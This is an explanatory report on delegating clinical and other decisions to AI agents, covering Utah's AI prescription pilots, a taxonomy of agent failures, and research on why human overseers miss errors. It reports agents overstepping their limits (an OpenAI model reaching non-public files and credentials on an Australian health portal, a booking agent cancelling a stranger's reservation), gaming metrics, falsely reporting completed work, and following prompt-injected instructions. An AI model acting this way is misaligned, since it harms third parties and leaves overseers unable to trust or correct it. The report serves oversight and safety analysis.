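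A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. If a renewal counts as appropriate whenever either doctor accepted it, the agreement rises to 97%. That figure overstates the agreement, because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A better comparison is how often two doctors agree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary differences of opinion between doctors.

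The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company wants a high rate of agreement. They had also already seen the software's recommendation, which may have swayed them. Their agreement still suggests that the software seldom reaches a conclusion that a doctor would reject on the same facts. But the doctors relied on information that the software had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, both could make the same mistake and count as agreeing. Agreement about a renewal also does not show whether the patient's blood pressure stayed under control in the following months.

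The evidence on harm is reassuring so far, but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that, after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when a user deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

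The state has since started an independent review to check the company's data. Fierce Healthcare mentioned the review in August but gave no findings. Until the review produces findings, the main evidence for relaxing doctors' checks comes from the company that would benefit.

### The medical board's objection

State officials did not consult their own medical board before the launch. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and called for immediate suspension. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because it gives a doctor the chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, it warned, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

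The state refused the next day. Officials replied that the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care because doctors were reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to look at the data.

The dispute was partly about different phases of the pilot, with the board objecting to the later phases and the state defending the one then under way. The state has the stronger case on immediate danger while doctors check every renewal, but those checks do not address the board's concern about what happens when they end. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. ABC News also reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

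Relations have since improved. The policy office set up a joint working group with the board and, in its slides, asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

### Accountability and widening scope

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a JAMA Health Forum commentary in which Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy at Stanford, raised several concerns. Little evidence of the system's performance existed before launch, and Mello found no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the results. Doctronic had told the state that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but the company's founders were among the study's authors. The cases were also urgent-care consultations, so the result does not show that the system can tell when a blood-pressure drug has stopped working.

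Mello also thought it was unclear who would be responsible for an error. Doctronic's published terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's policy office proposed that Doctronic drop the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to renewals. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor would.

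She also worried about "scope creep", because once a health system has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at first. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing how many escalations doctors thought unnecessary. Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss later. Doctors checked the original system in the first phase, so the 91% would no longer describe a retuned one. The policy office has said it is not rushing to reduce overcaution. That is sensible, but it would be safer to repeat some of the checks after any change that makes the software approve more requests.

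In response to some of these criticisms, the state has published results and begun an outside evaluation, and its slides list Mello among its advisers.

### The case for access and cost

State officials and Doctronic argue for the pilot by citing an estimate that missed medication contributes to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs at least $100 billion. Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting the prescription, which includes the price of the drug as well as a lack of refills, so easier renewals could prevent only part of that 30%.

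In its proposal to the state, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Patients may wait weeks or months for a first appointment. Doctronic's software can respond in minutes at any hour, and Becker's Hospital Review reports a price of $4 a renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists adherence, workload and cost among the measures the pilot will track.

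The state acknowledged in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefit, partly because it planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases. The first phase cannot save doctors much time, since a doctor still reviews each renewal. Doctors also use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in. Automatic renewal could remove that occasion for preventive care, according to Stanford's summary. Patients without a doctor have no such visit to lose, so they are likely to benefit most, but they are also the patients about whom the software has the least information.

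### Who had joined by October 2026

Doctronic is no longer the only company with such an agreement. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, excluding antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must pass the patient to a clinician on any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. On 5 October 2026 the state announced agreements with three more companies, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

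- August AI may renew existing prescriptions for adults whose condition is stable. It checks pharmacy records much as Doctronic does.
- Expect Fitness may use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems.
- Nolla Health may use AI to prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne.

Nolla's agreement goes further than the others on prescribing because its system starts treatments, rather than only continuing ones a doctor chose. The system works from photographs of the patient's face. The state has kept the risk low by allowing only creams and gels and excluding patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two doctors will review every prescription in the first stage, which will cover 100 patients, and that a second stage will cover 400.

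Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two large health systems, signed broader agreements on data privacy and governance that let them test AI tools and report back. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist, Intermountain's chief strategy officer, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. University of Utah Health's chief innovation officer spoke of having "a human in the loop".

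The three new companies all begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's work, and Doctronic was still in its first phase in August. No announcement from the state or the companies shows that any of these pilots has begun renewing or prescribing before a clinician reviews the decision. Utah is now prepared to delegate more kinds of decisions, although it has not finished testing the first. This would be more worrying if doctors had already stopped reviewing decisions, and separate agreements let officials examine each new use. But each agreement has its own reviews to finish and its own decision about when to end them, and the state has about 40 more proposals to consider.

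### Insurance approvals under WISeR

A health system can also delegate the decision to pay. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in January 2026. The trial expands the use of prior authorisation in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Under prior authorisation, the insurer must agree that a treatment qualifies before it goes ahead. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A doctor can skip the advance request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

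In WISeR, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to make any recommendation against payment, because the main danger to the patient is a needless refusal. Utah's first phase instead requires a doctor to approve each prescription renewal before it goes out, since the main danger there is a drug the patient should no longer take.

Such a safeguard depends on how the clinician reaches the decision. ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), reported that doctors at the private insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. If the account is right, the software decided nearly all of the refusals, even though a doctor signed each one.

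WISeR also gives the reviewing companies a financial interest in the outcome, because CMS pays them a share of the spending their reviews prevent. CMS adjusts the payment for quality. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it, or can appeal once Medicare has refused the claim. The trial runs until the end of 2031. Early figures on speed and refusals cannot show whether WISeR works, because a high refusal rate could mean that the companies are catching waste or that they are blocking good care. Data on how often refused requests later succeed, and on what happened to patients who gave up, would be more informative.

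### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and some already trust an automated pump to supply it. Insulin is far more dangerous than most of the drugs on Utah's list, and an overdose can kill within hours. The pump uses a sensor's readings to predict blood glucose, then raises, lowers or pauses the flow of insulin without anyone approving each dose. With most systems, users still tell the pump about meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly for the pump to control the rise in glucose after a large meal by itself.

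Manufacturers gradually gave automated systems more control over insulin doses. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system that could stop insulin when glucose fell too low. A system approved in 2016 could also raise or lower the background dose, and by 2019 one could add correction doses on its own. The first step was the safest because a short pause in insulin does much less harm than an overdose.

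The evidence for automated insulin delivery is stronger than the evidence for AI prescription renewal. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a pump and sensor they managed themselves. The share of time that glucose was within the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the other group. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tube delivering the insulin failed.

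That trial measured patients' glucose, while Utah's data so far measure whether doctors agree with the software. The difference comes partly from the task. Glucose readings show the effect of an insulin system's decisions within an hour or two, so the system can correct a small error with the next dose. A renewal may go wrong over months, and the software receives that information only if the patient comes back and reports the relevant symptom. The insulin system also makes one kind of decision from one main measurement, so engineers can test it on simulated patients much as they would test a relay, but they cannot test a chatbot on everything a person might type.

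The pump has a simpler fallback too. If the sensor stops reporting, the pump returns to a background dose that the patient and clinician set in advance, and the patient can test their glucose with a drop of blood and take over the dosing. Someone with diabetes practises this skill and has a strong reason to notice trouble, while a doctor who samples 5% of renewals has less reason to notice and may lose practice at renewals over time.

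Insulin pumps can still be unsafe in other ways. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem recalled a version of its pump's phone app because a fault could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. The dosing software had worked as intended, and many users would have thought the app harmless.

Utah could adopt the pumps' most useful feature for some of its drugs by checking each decision against a measured result. For a blood-pressure tablet, it could require a week of home-monitor readings before the software renews the prescription, and another week of readings a month later. That would add work for patients, some of whom do not own a monitor. It would also do little for antidepressants, because the software would still have to rely on what patients chose to report.

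## How an agent with valid authority can do harm

An agent with valid authority, such as one that renews prescriptions for a clinic, can still go wrong in at least five ways:

- Plain error: the agent attempts the right task, within its permissions, and gets it wrong.
- Specification gaming: the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats what the person wanted.
- Action outside the authorised scope: the agent uses data, systems or commands that nobody permitted it to use.
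- Obedience to someone who is not the principal: the agent follows instructions from someone other than the person or organisation it acts for.
- A false report: the agent's account of its work does not match what happened.

These definitions describe what happened rather than what the agent intended, so an investigator can apply them without deciding whether a language model has intentions. One incident may involve several of these failures.

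### Plain error

Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments and its public health insurance, Medicare, calculates age pensions on a mainframe system about 40 years old. An update in June 2010 introduced a fault that went unresolved for a decade and led to $19.8 million in overpayments, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*. The system was authorised to calculate pensions and did not exceed that authority, but it calculated them wrongly.

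Tests after the update missed the fault. The agency had no independent calculation to compare with the system's results, and it had trained its staff to trust those results. It could not produce a document listing the rules that the software applied. In principle, a fairly simple remedy for this kind of failure is to calculate a sample of payments another way and look for differences.

Wrong payments would probably be harder to find if an AI agent had made them. A faulty formula makes the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, so an auditor who finds one wrong payment can look for others like it. A language model may handle one case correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly, so checking a sample would show how often it fails but not which of the remaining cases it got wrong.

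### The booking agent

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used a gym booking to illustrate specification gaming. An Australian man, Andrew, had asked OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks by itself, to book his classes. It first reserved places much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. When he was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether there was a way to move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. He told it to put the person back, but it could not, so the person would have to rejoin the list.

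The agent had achieved its goal of moving Andrew up the list, but in a way he did not want. It had also exceeded its scope, since nobody had permitted it to cancel a stranger's reservation. Andrew could have addressed the first problem by telling the agent to leave other people's bookings alone, and the booking software could have addressed the second by refusing a cancellation from anyone except the person who held the place. The software restriction is more dependable, because a user who has to list every forbidden shortcut will miss some.

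An agent can game a performance measure without exploiting a security flaw. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected users' accounts of agents that had disappointed them. In one account, a company measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' support requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. Marking requests as resolved was part of the agent's job, so no permission check would have stopped it, and the company's measure would have shown an improvement.

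### The Medicare portal

A much more serious case of action outside the authorised scope occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

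According to OpenAI, as reported in *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the information and then took unauthorised actions that let it see more than the public could. It reached internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal. The portal is separate from the systems that handle people's claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at three other Australian bodies that hold health or crime data, but not individual crime or medical records there.

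Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, supply most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review that followed the July attack on Hugging Face |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
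| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to identify the incident and another four to tell the government. Albanese complained about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI admitted both the unauthorised access and a poor response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

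At the October hearing, Kwon apologised again and called the response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone, and that it had learned to share even partial information. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended.

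In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had reached. The company may have learned more as its review continued, but for more than two weeks Services Australia had to judge the danger partly from a description that was wrong on an important point.

OpenAI could give its model a question to research, but it could not give the model authority over Services Australia's files, because OpenAI had none. The question was a harmless one about skin medicines, and someone who reviewed only the assignment would probably have approved it. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring, which are reasonable remedies because they limit where an agent can go, however harmless its task looks.

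### Instructions from the wrong person

A hospital's agent acts for the hospital, which is its principal. It may also read patients' messages, letters from other clinics and suppliers' web pages. The agent's language model receives all of this as text, just as it receives the hospital's instructions, and may act on an instruction it finds there. Security researchers call planting such an instruction prompt injection. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that prompt injection can redirect an agent that operates software through a mouse and keyboard.

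This failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose a specialist's letter includes a request for her own secretary to cancel the patient's earlier appointments. The hospital's agent reads its copy and cancels the appointments in the hospital's calendar. It has permission to cancel appointments and truthfully reports doing so, but nobody at the hospital asked it to. Requests for information can cause similar confusion. One user in the study by Mittal and colleagues was surprised when an agent replied with real customers' names and reservation times. An agent that gives such information to anyone who asks is treating every caller as its principal.

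Hospitals can reduce the danger by having the agent accept instructions only from particular people through a particular channel, and treat everything else as information rather than instructions. This is difficult to enforce inside the model, so the software around it also has to check who requested an action.

Zhu and Cai also distinguish the principal from the people whom an agent's actions affect. The stranger on the gym's waiting list had delegated nothing to Andrew's agent. As IBTimes UK points out in *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told this person why the place had disappeared. Perfect obedience to a principal would not protect such people, who need their own ways to learn what an agent has done to them and to contest it.

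### False reports

An agent can also do harm by misreporting its work. In another of the accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent told to update 15 files reported that it had done so, but the user later found that one file had not changed. A programmer can check by opening the file, but if a hospital's agent wrongly reports that it has sent a referral, the clinic may find out only when the patient calls to ask about the appointment.

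False reports make the other failures harder to find. Andrew learned what had happened to the stranger only because his agent told him. He then had it write to the booking software's supplier about the flaw. If it had reported only that he was now third on the list, the case might never have reached a newspaper or a government agency. Publicly known incidents may therefore overrepresent agents that report their actions truthfully.

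The remedy is to check the result rather than rely on the agent's summary. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the system's actual state with the objective and its limits, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute.

### One missed blood test

The differences between the five failures matter most when they lead to the same harm. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to keep its list of overdue blood tests short. The agent is allowed to send reminders, book tests and close entries that no longer apply. One patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clots and requires regular blood tests because too much of it causes bleeding. Her entry disappears from the list, she has no test, and three weeks later she goes to an emergency department with a bleed. The table gives five possible explanations for this.

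| Failure | What the agent did | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Filed another patient's result under her name | Match results on a second identifier, and test the agent on patients with similar names |
| Specification gaming | Closed her entry because a shorter list counted as success | Measure the agent by tests completed, and not by the length of the list |
| Action outside the scope | Cancelled her doctor's order for the test, which it had no permission to touch | Block the agent's account from changing orders |
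| Obedience to the wrong person | Closed her entry because another clinic's letter told that clinic's staff to do so | Accept instructions only from named hospital staff |
| False report | Told the clinic that it had booked her test when the booking had failed | Confirm each booking in the laboratory's own system |

A remedy from one row may be useless in another. Blocking changes to orders would not prevent the gaming, since closing entries is part of the agent's job. A more capable model might confuse fewer patients but also find more ways to shorten the list. Confirming bookings would not help a patient whose entry the agent has already closed.

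One check can detect failures from different rows more easily than one safeguard can prevent them. If the hospital compared the laboratory's records with the pharmacy's list of patients on warfarin every week, it would find this patient whichever explanation was true. It would still need a detailed record of the agent's actions to find out what had failed and choose the right repair.

Experienced users already seem to match remedies to failures in this way. Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would respond to particular failures. Those asked about an agent that overstepped its authority tended to suggest changing its permissions, while those asked about false reports or gaming were more inclined to check the work themselves.

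### What users report about their agents

That study is one of the broadest attempts so far to catalogue the ways delegation disappoints people who delegate. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, sorted these into categories, and used a language model to search larger samples for categories they had missed. They ended up with 23 categories in seven groups. A second program built on a language model then applied the categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

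| Group | Typical complaint | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It acts outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It gives a wrong answer with confidence, or flatters the user | 6.8% |
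| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% |

The groups overlap only partly with the five failures. "Deceptive optimisation" is specification gaming, "misrepresentation" covers false reports, and most of the failures under "autonomy boundaries" are actions outside the scope. Obedience to the wrong person has no category of its own. The study deliberately excludes plain errors, such as failing to solve a programming problem, because its subject is how agents behave, not how able they are. The largest category, at 15.4%, is agents that keep running without making progress. For a programmer this mostly wastes money and time. In a hospital, a stalled agent could leave a queue of referrals unsent while its status still reads "working".

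These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to post about something that annoyed them. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found, though it was nearly always right when it reported one.

A survey of 73 people who often used agents, nearly half of them software engineers, was conducted to measure more accurately how often these failures occur. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Only 4 of the 17 people asked about gaming had experienced it, and 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, but 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress, and 15 of 17 had seen one give in to the user despite the evidence. These figures are rough because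 so few people were asked about each category, but they show that gaming, which made up 1.9% of complaints, is not extremely rare among people who use agents often. The ranking of failures in the survey had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit.

Participants' memories were also unreliable without prompting. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific delegation failure, and together they recalled just 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants reported having experienced all 23 between them. A hospital that asked its staff whether a new agent had caused any problems could likewise miss failures they had experienced.

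Participants also tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. These included bypassed security controls, serious steps taken without asking, and reports of actions that never happened. The ratings were opinions about scenarios, and people who had experienced a failure usually rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where users can often compare the files before and after, and someone who delegates medical or utility work may see less of what the agent changed.

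### Reliability over long tasks

A long task gives every kind of failure more chances to occur. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that a single wrong step spoils the task, and that the steps are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting two steps right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 50 steps it is

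0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

and about 39 tasks in every 100 would fail. Now suppose that a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and that someone corrects them before the agent goes on. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing the task becomes

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

so only about 5 tasks in 100 would fail. The check makes a large difference, but it also creates work. It would find at least one error in about 36 of every 100 tasks, and a person or another system would have to put each one right.

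The steps in a real task are often not independent. If an agent misreads a patient's weight at the start, every dose it calculates from that weight will be wrong. An agent that misunderstands one record in a hundred might get all 50 steps wrong for that patient and make no mistakes with anyone else. It would be 99% reliable per step and would also complete 99% of its tasks, compared with 61% if its errors were independent. The reverse can also happen, when an early mistake puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes become more likely. Reliability per step therefore cannot be used to predict success over a whole task without knowing how the errors cluster.

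A check can miss an error when it relies on the same faulty information as the agent. A reviewer who uses the same misread patient weight will approve every dose based on it, so a check that catches nine in ten random slips may catch none of these errors. The problem is worse when the agent reviews its own work, and some users in the study by Mittal and colleagues complained that agents graded themselves too generously. Specification gaming can also defeat a check completely, because the agent produces exactly what the check tests for.

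METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how reliably models complete whole tasks. It estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated this length at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80%. The first figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

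The gap between the two figures is wider than a constant error rate would produce. At a constant rate, the task length at 80% success would be about a third of the length at 50%, or at least 5 hours here instead of 3. One likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails at some short ones for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. A manager could not rely on short tasks being safe.

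Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for much of this work, since a pharmacy could not tolerate an agent that got one order in five wrong. Zhu and Cai add that METR's tasks are comparatively clean, and that the time a person needs for a task does not show how long an agent can safely run unattended. They also cite τ-bench, a test of service tasks in which agents that sometimes succeeded were much less likely to succeed on every repeated attempt. A hospital needs this consistency because it will give an agent nearly the same task thousands of times.

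Tests of this sort also provide little evidence about recovery. In the research Zhu and Cai reviewed, the evidence that agents can operate more kinds of system was stronger than the evidence that they can recover from mistakes or that anyone can independently verify their work. Researchers did much of the testing in environments they could reset afterwards, which a hospital cannot do with a patient.

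### Are these faults of the agent?

Many people would blame these failures on human carelessness with testing and permissions, not on the agents. IBTimes UK attributes the weakness in the gym case to the booking software rather than the AI, because the software did not enforce its own rules. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, although he accepted that OpenAI's response had fallen short. On this view, a well-tested agent with narrow permissions, working among properly secured systems, would have harmed nobody.

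The reply is largely right about actions outside the authorised scope. Better software would have protected the stranger's place on the waiting list, and tighter network restrictions could have kept OpenAI's model away from the portal. Zhu and Cai also lend the reply some support by treating an agent as four parts: the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the environment it works in, and the person or institution that delegates to it. Researchers have shown that changing the connecting software can alter a coding agent's performance while the model stays the same, so not every failure can be attributed to the model.

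But the model is still one of the four parts, and permissions do much less to prevent the other failures. The agent that marked support requests as resolved needed the permission it used, and so did the imagined agent that cancelled appointments because of someone else's letter. Testing also has limits. The pension system's tests missed a fault in fixed calculations, which are far easier to test than an agent that works out its own steps.

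The reply also relies on hindsight. After any incident, an investigator can name a permission that should have been narrower or a test that someone should have run. To show that agents add no danger of their own, defenders of the reply would have to name those permissions and tests beforehand, for tasks that the agent will carry out in ways nobody has specified. They would also have to leave the agent enough freedom to be useful.

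Many systems are safe partly because the people who use them do not try everything possible. The gym's booking software relied on customers not cancelling one another's places, and most customers would not have looked for the flaw or thought it acceptable to use it. An agent that searches for any route to its goal removes that protection. Secure software would restore it, but a hospital can secure only its own systems, and its agent may also reach those of pharmacies, insurers and suppliers. Services Australia, for example, had given OpenAI's model no task and did not know it was there.

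## Why human overseers miss failures

Most plans for delegating work to AI agents assume that a person will notice when an agent goes wrong. Research on automation, some of it decades older than language models, gives reasons to doubt this, even when the person is skilled and conscientious.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, set out the classic version in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She reported no new experiment and argued from earlier research and from what was known about process control. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

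1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. The automatic system now does the work that used to provide the practice.
3. Taking over also requires knowing what the process has been doing. Someone who controls a plant by hand builds up this knowledge all day, while someone who only watches may have to work it out after the alarm sounds.
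4. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
5. The failures left to the operator tend to be unusual ones that the designers did not foresee, so they call for more skill than ordinary operation does.

She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

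An alarm can do some of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automated plant that needs an out-of-practice operator to step in once in ten years may still be safer than one that people run by hand every day. But a safety case that counts on the operator as a dependable backup is weak unless it explains how that person stays prepared.

### Four ways to miss a failure

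Bainbridge's argument combines several weaknesses in human oversight that later researchers have studied separately. The table shows how four of them apply to a doctor who oversees an agent's prescription renewals.

| Effect | What happens | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A person accepts an automated suggestion despite evidence against it | Sees a poor kidney result but approves because the agent recommended renewal |
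| Falling vigilance | A person detects fewer rare problems as the watch goes on | Reads the first files closely and skims the two-hundredth |
| Loss of awareness | A person no longer knows what the system has done or is doing | Takes over a case and cannot tell which tests the agent has already ordered |
| Deskilling | A person loses the ability to do the task without the machine | Has not chosen a dose for a year and no longer recognises a wrong one |

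Automation bias can affect a rested expert on the first case of the day, vigilance can fall within an hour, and deskilling probably takes months. A break would therefore help a tired doctor but not one who had forgotten how to choose a dose.

### Wrong advice from AI

In a randomised trial of automation bias published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written case descriptions. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI advice, and their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the trial, notes that visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

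Supporting citations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had a citation that seemed to support it. Citations also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without.

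Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

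People may take more care with real patients than with these test cases, but *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs. People also seem to rely more on an automated answer when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. That is a bad sign for supervising agents that take dozens of steps.

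### One dangerous request among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of whether people catch a rare danger. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to write software with the company's coding agent, which repeatedly asked permission for its next step. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of these requests. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the command caused no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

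About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. Falling vigilance could explain this decline, but not why five in six testers missed the command even near the start. Many had probably never been reading the requests closely.

The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and had less at stake than an engineer running live systems, so hospital staff might not score 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it published the test to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests wear people down, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims about the automatic check.

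### Losing track of the system

Even an alert, skilled person may not know what an automatic system has been doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to choose routes for car journeys with the help of an expert system, an early form of AI built from rules. They compared five arrangements, from choosing by hand to full automation, and then made the system fail. People who had been using full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had been choosing by hand. They had noticed much the same facts about the journey but understood less well what those facts meant for the choice of route. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced this loss of understanding.

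Route planning in a laboratory differs greatly from running a power grid, where a few seconds' delay could matter far more, but operators are also much better trained. Still, the experiment suggests that showing an overseer more data may not restore awareness. An operator could have every reading on the screen and still need several minutes to work out why the agent had closed a valve.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

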